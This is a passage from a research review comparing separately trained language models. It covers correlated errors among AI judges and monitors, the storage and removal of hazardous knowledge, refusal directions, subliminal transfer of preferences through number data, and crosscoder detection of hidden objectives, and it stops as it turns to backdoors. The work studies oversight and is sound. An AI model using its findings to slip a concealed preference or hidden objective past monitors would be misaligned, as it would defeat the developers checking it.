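No one seems to have repeated the 2025 analyses on 2026 models. The closest evidence is from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The researchers asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. RewardBench covers several kinds of task, and PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety.

| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF error correlation |
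|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the stronger judges shared more of their errors. Errors were about as correlated between stronger judges from different developers as they were among the three Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard the open-weight judges found each item barely changed the RewardBench result. The safety results are mixed, since the Gemini models were no more accurate than the open-weight models and their errors were hardly more correlated.

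Wrong labels are a more serious concern. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 4% of items, each would score about 92% and their errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of labels at random and found little effect on the correlation, but they did this for the open-weight judges, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels hardly matter. On safety questions, strong models may also agree on a standard that differs from the labellers'.

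*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) gives weaker evidence. The agreement score between models rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. However, the newer group contained more of the strongest models, so date and capability are hard to separate. Agreement with human readers also rose by a similar factor. A continued rise is plausible, but these studies don't establish one.

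### How much does a second reviewer help?

Suppose two reviewers, such as a person and a model that monitors another model's work, each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. In general, if each misses a share p and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same problem 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of the time. The second reviewer then catches only 45% of the problems that the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent.

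The formula requires the correlation between misses, with each miss recorded as 1 and anything else as 0. Neither CAPA nor Spiro's forecast correlation can be substituted for it. Hossain and colleagues' figures are close to the right kind, but they include every wrong choice, not just missed problems.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 models that had to approve or reject claims, solutions and computer code. In their mathematical model, each reviewer has a hidden score for every case and makes an error when the score passes a cutoff. The scores of open-weight models from different families correlated at about 0.6, a figure that is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. For reviewers with accuracy a and score correlation ρ, the error rate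 of a majority vote never falls below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be wrong 4.9% of the time.

A less accurate judge with different weaknesses can be as useful as a second strong one. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the six strongest judges were 89% accurate on average, and errors by those from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42. The average correlation between a strong judge and a weaker, open-weight one was only 0.07. With the formula adjusted for unequal error rates, these averages imply that two strong judges would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a strong and a weak judge on about 4.8%. But the strong and weak judges would disagree on about 35% of items, compared with 11% for two strong ones, and someone would have to settle each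 disagreement.

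## Is hazardous knowledge stored in the same way across models?

Separately trained models can share hazardous knowledge as well as mistakes. Hazardous knowledge means facts and know-how that could help someone cause serious harm, such as in biology or cybersecurity. To give such help, a model needs specific facts about the hazard and the general science behind them. Whether it answers also depends on whether it recognises that the request is harmful. Models learn these three things from different material and partly at different stages of training, so they could share one without sharing the others.

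### Do models know the same hazardous facts?

Models probably learn published dual-use material (research with both beneficial and harmful uses) the way they learn other text. If so, most models trained on the web have learned the facts that textbooks and news reports repeat, but they differ in which rare technical details they have learned. This is an inference from studies of ordinary facts and memorised passages, and no one seems to have tested it on hazardous facts.

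The obvious test would use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option questions on knowledge that is related to hazards but safe to publish. Researchers usually report only total scores, which are a poor measure of overlap. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which come from different developers. The models scored 83% and 79% on the biology questions, so the share that both got right must be at least 62%. They scored 58% and 51% on the cybersecurity questions, where that share could be anywhere from 8% to 51%. Comparing the answers question by question would give the exact share, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

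Agreement on WMDP could also overstate how much knowledge models share. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Two models that had both learned to do this would agree on many questions without knowing the facts.

Developers can also make otherwise similar models differ in the hazardous facts they know by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, all with the same design and amount of text. Before training some of the models, they removed documents that contained terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main corpus. These filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on subjects outside biology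 hardly changed. Several large developers have said that they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details, so outsiders cannot predict which models lack which facts.

The filtered models lacked the hazardous facts, but they could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer.

### The general science behind the facts

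Much of the evidence on how hazardous facts relate to general science comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning often damages other knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025) showed this with a harmless fact in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. When they made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, this also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as much as it weakened the fact about Paris.

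The reason lies in how training changes a weight matrix. For one token, the change is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations a that enter the matrix, and the gradient g of the loss at its outputs. The overlap between the changes for two facts is

cos(ΔW, ΔW′) = cos(a, a′) × cos(g, g′)

If the activations for the two facts have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the overlap is 0.84. The activations are similar because both sentences are about a country and its capital, and the next word in each should be a city's name. Most of the change therefore affects what the two facts have in common.

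*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found a similar overlap between hazardous and harmless biology. The researchers split a model's activations on hazardous text into directions, ranked by how much the activations varied along each. The 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text in Llama 3.1 8B, and 31% in Qwen 3.5 9B. These directions corresponded to broad subject terms and very common English words, while narrow technical details appeared in weaker ones. Standard unlearning methods made much of their change in the strongest directions, so they damaged general knowledge. Avoiding those directions removed far more of the target knowledge for the same damage.

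One reported result fits this account less well. According to the text, activations varied about four times as much on hazardous text as on harmless text along the strongest directions, but only about 1.3 times as much along the weakest. That would make the strongest directions more specific to hazardous text. The reported numbers may be wrong, since a caption in the paper uses a similar number for a different comparison. Better evidence for the account is that unlearning did less damage when it avoided the strongest directions.

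The overlap has limits, because a model cannot learn a hazardous subject fully from general text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, leaving out specialist papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics and all code in the programming language Lisp. They compared each one with a model of the same size trained on all the data, and measured how far through its training the full model was when it reached the same error on the missing subjects. A ratio of 0.6 would mean the full model reached that error 60% of the way through its training.

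This ratio fell as the models grew, while performance on general text stayed close to the full model's. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, whereas larger ones also learn material specific to the subject. If so, knowledge of a hazardous subject that models can't learn from general text matters more in larger models. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they measured errors in predicting text, not the ability to do anything harmful.

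### Choosing where a model stores a subject

Researchers can also decide in advance where a model will store a subject, so that they can remove it later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using ordinary biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons as a removable part. Three rules then governed training:

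| Text | Parts of the model in use | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Only the removable part |
| A tenth of the other articles | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The first rule directs biology knowledge into the removable part, and the second trains the rest of the model to work without that part. After training, the researchers set that part's weights to zero.

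At the same error on general text, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. The method also made training on general subjects about 5% less efficient. To check whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers trained the model on biology again. It needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained with strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the target subject, needed only 50.

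The method worked even when some labels were missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to the removable part of a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7% of that unlabelled text. Most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text had gone into the removable part, because the labelled text had already established Spanish there. New knowledge seems to collect where related knowledge already is. In ordinary training, where no one assigns subjects a place, chance events early on may decide where a subject ends up, but these experiments did not test that.

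Jin and colleagues moved hazardous knowledge within models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always active. The method, called REX, has four steps:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals.
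2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones. Both also train the router.
3. During this training, penalise the router when it sends too little hazardous text, or too much general text, to the new experts.
4. Remove the new experts and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25% on either.

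| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, original model | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| After clean-up, with the new experts put back | 81% | 62% | 71% |
| After clean-up, without the new experts | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| MMLU, original model | 82% | 85% | 74% |
| MMLU, after clean-up, without the new experts | 77% | 81% | 69% |

In Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back restored almost all the lost knowledge, so those experts clearly held it. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts before the clean-up lowered the biology score only from 79% to 64%, so the rest of the model still held much of the knowledge. But after the clean-up had suppressed that knowledge, putting the experts back raised the score from 30% to 62%. Intern-S2 had apparently stored many of the same facts in both the new experts and the rest of the model, so a search that finds one location for a fact may miss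 another.

Jin and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 lost less than 3 points on MMLU, a test of general ability, but that figure compares the model with and without its new experts. Compared with the original model, the loss was about 5 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test but accounted for 57–75% of the loss across the three models, which implies that scores in those subjects fell by roughly 20 points or more. Removing the hazardous material also removed a good deal of ordinary biology, as one would expect if the two overlap.

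Both methods show that where a model stores knowledge depends on training, since researchers can direct the same kind of knowledge to different places. Neither study compared where ordinary models store it. Jin and colleagues had to search for the relevant experts separately in each model and did not report whether the experts they found matched across models. Even a match between Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 would be hard to interpret, because the two have the same number of layers and experts and may not have been trained independently.

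### Recognising a harmful request

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, and models may share one more than the other. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each step by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The difference gives a harmfulness direction when measured at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction when measured at a formatting token just before the reply. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, a model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it.

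The researchers also found directions for harmfulness and refusal within the replies, and repeated the analysis in models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. They report that the two directions were separate within the replies in all five. Each direction also pointed roughly the same way in the reply as in the request. Within the request, the two directions were least separate in Mistral and Qwen.

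This recurrence is partly a product of the method, because Chua and colleagues compared the models at layers they chose because the pattern was clearest there. In an earlier layer of Llama, the directions were much closer together. Their more detailed analysis of Qwen also found the two directions nearly at right angles within the request and much closer together within the reply, the opposite of what the comparison between families suggests. The study is fair evidence that all five families distinguish harmfulness from refusal somewhere, but weaker evidence that they do so in the same way. The researchers computed the directions separately for each model, so they did not test whether one model's direction would work in another.

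Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention heads. They fitted a rotation between the two models' activations and used it to move a probe for harmful requests from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. On pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, the moved probe had an AUROC of 1.00. When they left the hardest category out of the training data and tested on it, the moved probe scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe.

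Bosco and Srinivasan slightly overstate their case when they argue that a rotation is too rigid to have created the match. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, has more than 8 million adjustable numbers and can line up any two models that both separate harmful from harmless prompts. The result on the hardest category is more persuasive, because the moved probe and the model's own probe lost accuracy together on a kind of request that neither had seen in training. The two models seem to treat many of the same things as harmful and to share some blind spots.

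Models seem to differ more in how they refuse hazardous requests than in how they recognize them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked both recognition and refusal through the training of OLMo 3. After 1,000 steps, the model's representation of moral content was already close to its final pretraining form, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. Fine-tuning later rotated it by about 40 degrees but otherwise left it largely intact. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.16 to its nearest equivalent before fine-tuning, so most of it came from the developer's later training. The trigger for refusal also seemed to differ between model families. It was a narrow signal of harm in OLMo and broader moral content in Llama, although only the OLMo result comes from a full causal test.

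The components involved in refusal are also in different places in different models. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), the attention heads most closely tied to refusal are in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen models, but spread through earlier layers in Gemma. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that even models with the same training data and safety training differ in which harmful requests they refuse if their pretraining seeds are different.

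General science is probably the most widely shared of the three. It appears in so many documents that chance or a filter aimed at hazards is unlikely to remove much of it, and a model needs it to be useful. The evidence for this is indirect, whereas researchers have directly transferred a probe for harmful requests between independently trained models. Rare hazardous details are the least likely to be shared, and even if two models both learned the same detail, there is little reason to expect them to store it in the same place.

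## Can a preference pass between models through unrelated data?

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up a preference from another through text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect depends on accidental links inside a model, for example between owls and certain three-digit numbers, so it can be used to test whether separately trained models form the same links.

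### Owls in the numbers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give one model, the teacher, a preference, usually through a hidden instruction such as "You love owls."
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction.

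When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student shared a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors worked on the original study, reports that the effect disappeared when the base models differed, for example with GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student.

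Dubiński and colleagues found the same contrast with a skill. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed answers that mentioned counting or spelling. Training a fresh copy of Qwen3.6 on the remaining answers raised its letter-counting score from 27% to 44%. Nemotron, a model from another developer, scored 9.5% after training on Qwen's answers, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 81%.

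When a preference fails to pass between two different models, the cause may be the training method rather than the difference between the models, because the effect is sensitive to how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The student, which started from the same base model, named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when training could change each weight matrix in only one direction. With 500,000 lists, unrestricted training also passed on the preference strongly.

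A student sometimes acquires the subject of its teacher's preference without the sentiment. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, students of the loving and hating teachers did differ, so how much of the sentiment passes on depends on the trait.

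### Why the same starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Let f(θ) be the outputs of a model with weights θ on the training prompts. Teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. This changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where the Jacobian J is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each weight.

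The student tries to match the teacher by reducing ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)‖². One step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, moves it by

η JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with the teacher's step is

η d·(JᵀJd) = η ‖Jd‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if Jd is zero. If d was a gradient step that strengthened a liking for owls, imitating the teacher's outputs also strengthens that liking in the student, or at least does not weaken it, even if the outputs are not about owls.

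Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the first weight controls its preference for owls. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 3, which raises its output by 3. A student that starts with the same weights and trains on the teacher's output changes its weights by η(3, 6), so its first weight rises too.

A student with different starting weights might have J = (−1, 2). To raise its output, its weights move by η(−3, 6), which lowers the first weight. This example understates the obstacle to transfer, because in a separately trained model the first weight would probably have a different function. The student's outputs would also have differed from the teacher's before the teacher acquired its preference, and much of the training would go toward reducing that difference.

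The guarantee fails for such pairs, but transfer can still happen. Let J_T and J_S be the two models' Jacobians, and let t be the direction in the student's weights that most increases its liking for owls. Setting aside the gap that already existed, the first training step changes that liking by an amount proportional to

(J_S t)·(J_T d)

The first factor is how the student's numbers would change if it came to like owls, and the second is how the teacher's numbers did change. The preference passes even between separately trained models if these changes are similar, meaning that both models link owls to the same numbers, but the expected effect is zero if the changes are unrelated.

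Even for models with a common start, the guarantee covers only the first small step, because J changes as the student's weights change (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026; *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). It also sets no minimum size for the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that much of the signal is lost when the student copies only a few outputs of a much wider network.

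### How an instruction reaches the student

In the usual experiment, the teacher's preference comes from a hidden instruction that changes none of its weights, so the mathematical argument does not directly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to extend the argument to this case. They computed a steering vector, the average change that the instruction caused in the teacher's activations. Adding this vector to a model without the instruction produced numbers that passed on the preference, and removing it from an instructed teacher eliminated nearly all of the effect. Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. Adding a constant vector to a layer is equivalent to changing some of its weights, so the mathematical argument applies approximately.

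Blank and colleagues suggest that a vector for cats has some effects that would be much the same in any model, such as more talk of cats, but that its side effects on numbers are specific to one model. They tested this by having Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 each predict the other's numbers. Each model's vector helped most in predicting numbers that the same model had written, and OLMo's vector made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This evidence is indirect because they did not train either model on the other's numbers.

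The steering-vector account may not hold for every model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* and found no clear sign of such a vector in students of instructed teachers. They computed the vector they looked for from requests such as "Tell me about cats", so it may differ from the one an instruction produces. But steering vectors trained directly on the instructed teachers' numbers did not reliably pass on the preference either.

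Hadley and Gultepe make the strongest case that a preference can pass between two models only if they start with the same weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the shift in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the numbers carried the preference through their meaning, such as more nines because cats have nine lives, noise should have weakened the effect. They concluded that meaningless links in the weights carry the signal, and that two networks share such links only if they start with the same weights. But they trained no pairs with different starting weights. Their experiment is evidence that meaningless links can carry a preference, but it does not rule out other routes.

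### Changing one thing at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested such pairs. They made teachers by fine-tuning small base models to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists from each teacher. They measured the probability each student gave to the animal and subtracted the probability given by a control student, which was trained on numbers from the unmodified base model. They also trained two Pythia models from new starting weights to replace the faulty "weight-seed" runs.

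The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did for the same pair of models, and the gains among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain (percentage points) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
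| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
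| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

With about ten students for each control, some students would beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times. Among Pythia pairs with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, compared with no more than 586 in 95% of the shuffles. Transfer therefore does occur between separately trained models, at least in models this small.

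The selection makes weak transfer look stronger than it usually is. Nearly all same-model students beat the controls, so 35.3 points is close to a typical result. When starting weights and data order both differed, only 19% of students beat the controls, so the median of 0.8 excludes the other 81%. Averaged over all students, the same-model students gained 34 points more.

The pooled medians also combine animals with different results. For dogs, the median gain was 49.0 points within the same model and 5.6 when starting weights and data order both differed, compared with 22.8 and 0.4 for pigs. A small gain can still be a large relative change, because the untrained Pythia-160M models gave these animals a probability of only about 0.1–1.2%.

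Sharing pretraining's starting weights increased transfer much less than sharing the finished model. In Pythia, it added about 2 points on average, compared with pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order. In OLMo, it made no detectable difference. The researchers also retrained Pythia-160M from its original starting weights on the same data in the same order, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on different data orders. This fits the butterfly effect that Kwok and colleagues found.

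The gap was smaller in OLMo, 9.6 points against 2.5, mainly because same-model transfer was weaker. The two sets of experiments are hard to compare because the OLMo tests used only elephants and trained students for less time. In Pythia, same-model transfer peaked partway through training, while transfer between different models kept rising on average. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, training barely affected that ability.

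Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. Between Pythia models of different sizes that shared a data order, the median gain was 3.6 points from the larger model to the smaller and 0.9 in the other direction. Tang and colleagues compared snapshots from single pretraining runs and found that some were better teachers than students, or the reverse. They gave each snapshot one score as a teacher and another as a student. Within Pythia runs, the product of one snapshot's teacher score and the other's student score explained 85–97% of the variation in transfer. Failure to transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence that two models are incompatible.

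### What carries the preference?

Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of individual numbers were enough to pass on a preference. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. Then they took lists written by the unmodified model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt.

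The artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in same-model Pythia pairs and 5–36% in OLMo. Reassigning the frequencies among numbers with the same digit count greatly reduced the effect, so it mattered which numbers were frequent. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling numbers across the lists removed most of the effect.

The high Pythia figures come from unusual teachers that fine-tuning had trained to stop early. Their lists averaged little more than one number, so there was almost no order to remove. With twelve teachers that wrote longer lists, only 11% of the transfer survived at the end of pretraining. List length does not explain the lower OLMo figures, though, because the strongest OLMo teachers also mostly wrote a single number.

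A second experiment found no advantage for same-model pairs. The student wrote ordinary text, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The preference passed between Pythia models with different starting weights, data order or both, and in 26 of 30 pairs that differed in size or family. But this method gives the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M. Most of the signal that passed between different models therefore came from animal names.

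The same caution applies to "phantom transfer", in which preferences pass between model families through a teacher model's answers to ordinary instructions. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, often clear enough for a person to spot.

### Is a common start required?

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "starting weights". In the mathematical argument, they are the base model's finished weights, from which teacher and student begin fine-tuning. Hadley and Gultepe also reason about the random weights from which pretraining begins. The retrained copy of Pythia-160M had the same random weights and training data as the original, but its finished weights were different, and most of the transfer was lost.

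Tang and colleagues' results show that transfer doesn't strictly require the models to share a starting point. They used small base models, but Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer through numbers between larger chat models with different bases. Hadley and Gultepe's account is still a plausible explanation of why transfer is usually so much stronger within one model. Meaningless links peculiar to one set of weights could carry most of the effect, while links that several models learn carry a smaller part. Number frequencies are one candidate for that smaller part, since models trained on similar text may associate an animal with some of the same numbers. Nobody seems to have tested this, because Tang and colleagues ran the frequency experiment only within single pretraining runs.

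The relationships between preferences seem to be much more similar across models than the effects of those preferences on unrelated outputs. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher told to favour emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. They compared five models from several developers, always pairing a teacher with a student from the same base. In all five, preferences spread within broadly similar groups of colours, animals and cities, and correlations between models were typically 0.46–0.72.

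With number data, the effect is mostly model-specific, so the same data can change one model a lot and another very little. A developer who checks model-written data by training a different model on it could miss a preference or concealed behaviour that their own model would acquire.

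## Would a hidden objective be shared or specific to one model?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Its content is what the model is trying to bring about. Its machinery is what the model uses to pursue that goal, including concepts such as honesty and supervision and the components that turn those concepts into actions. Two models can share machinery even if their objectives differ in content. One might secretly favour its developer's products and another a political party, but both would need to judge whether anyone was checking their answers.

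A hidden objective could be specific to one developer's models if it came from data that only that developer uses. If a company fine-tunes its model on slanted text, there is no reason to expect other companies' models to pick up the same slant unless they are trained on the same text or on that model's outputs. But an objective could also be shared. If the usual training methods reward some strategy in almost every training run, separately trained models could all learn it.

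### How a crosscoder compares two models

Model diffing means comparing the insides of two models to find what one has and the other lacks. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and early published studies used it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied it to models with different architectures in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

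A crosscoder has one list of features and a separate set of directions for each model, like the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four models. It computes one score for each feature from model A's activations and another from model B's, averages the two, then keeps the few highest averages and sets the rest to zero. If "1989" is one token in A but two in B ("198" and "9"), the crosscoder uses each model's activations at the end of the number.

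Feature i therefore has a direction aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B. Their relative length shows which model uses the feature:

Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

R is 0.5 if both directions are equally long, and approaches 1 if the feature matters only to A.

Standard crosscoders favour shared features because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. Suppose a feature for a shared concept would remove 1 unit of error in each model, and a feature for a concept found only in model A would remove 1.5 units. A crosscoder with room for one more feature will learn the shared concept, which removes 2 units in total, even though the other feature would reduce model A's error more.

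Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features for each model. It minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + αL

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. The crosscoder rebuilds ĥ_A only from shared features and those reserved for A, and ĥ_B only from shared features and those reserved for B. The last term revives features that have stopped responding to anything. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

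The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated version recovered more of those 102 than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to one model, and others matched no concept at all. The design carries this risk because training pushes every reserved feature into use, however few concepts are specific to each model. The size of a reserved set therefore does not show how much two models differ.

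### What the crosscoders found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They then steered the models with the reserved features that looked most relevant to behaviour.

| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Qwen3-8B | Gives propaganda-like answers | Answers more truthfully about Tiananmen Square, which it otherwise refuses to discuss |
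| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Asserts American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses harmless requests, such as one for a sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |

Earlier work gave the researchers reason to look for the political features, but they did not know about the copyright feature in advance. They also found a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. That is not an independent replication, because DeepSeek built the model by further training Qwen3-8B base, which may already have had the feature.

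To check whether a feature was specific to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a stitching map trained separately from the crosscoder. They steered the first model with the feature and the second with the mapped version, then had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the answers were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not carry over at all. The features in the table all scored 5. Across a larger sample, the dedicated crosscoder's reserved features scored 5 more often than the features that a standard crosscoder had most strongly associated with one model.

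A score of 5 can also mean that the map was poor, which may be why Chen and colleagues' stitching maps failed to transfer a steering vector for Latvian. Chinese politics probably makes up little of the web and chat text in this study, so a map could fail on it even if Llama had a similar direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept of CCP alignment.

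Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders with different seeds or different numbers of reserved features. The broad CCP feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one for the Chinese position on Taiwan, in two or three. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

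These results are good evidence that political slant and refusal rules can be specific to one developer's models, but none of the features was a hidden objective. Anyone who asks Qwen about Tiananmen Square can see the behaviour. An objective that affected a model only in rare situations might leave little trace in the 100 million tokens of ordinary text that the crosscoders were trained on. In preliminary tests, the method also worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison that would matter most if the objective came from fine-tuning.

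The same crosscoder also gives evidence of shared mechanisms. Jiralerspong and Bricken computed a steering vector for sycophancy in Llama without using the crosscoder. They then found the shared features closest to it and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen, weighted by closeness. Adding the result to Qwen made it flatter users in much the same way. Llama and Qwen come from different developers, yet both seem to have a usable version of a concept that a manipulative model might use.

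### Do different backdoors use the same features?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a hidden trigger, such as a password or an unusual phrase. An attacker can add one by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the backdoor, just as they may miss a hidden objective.

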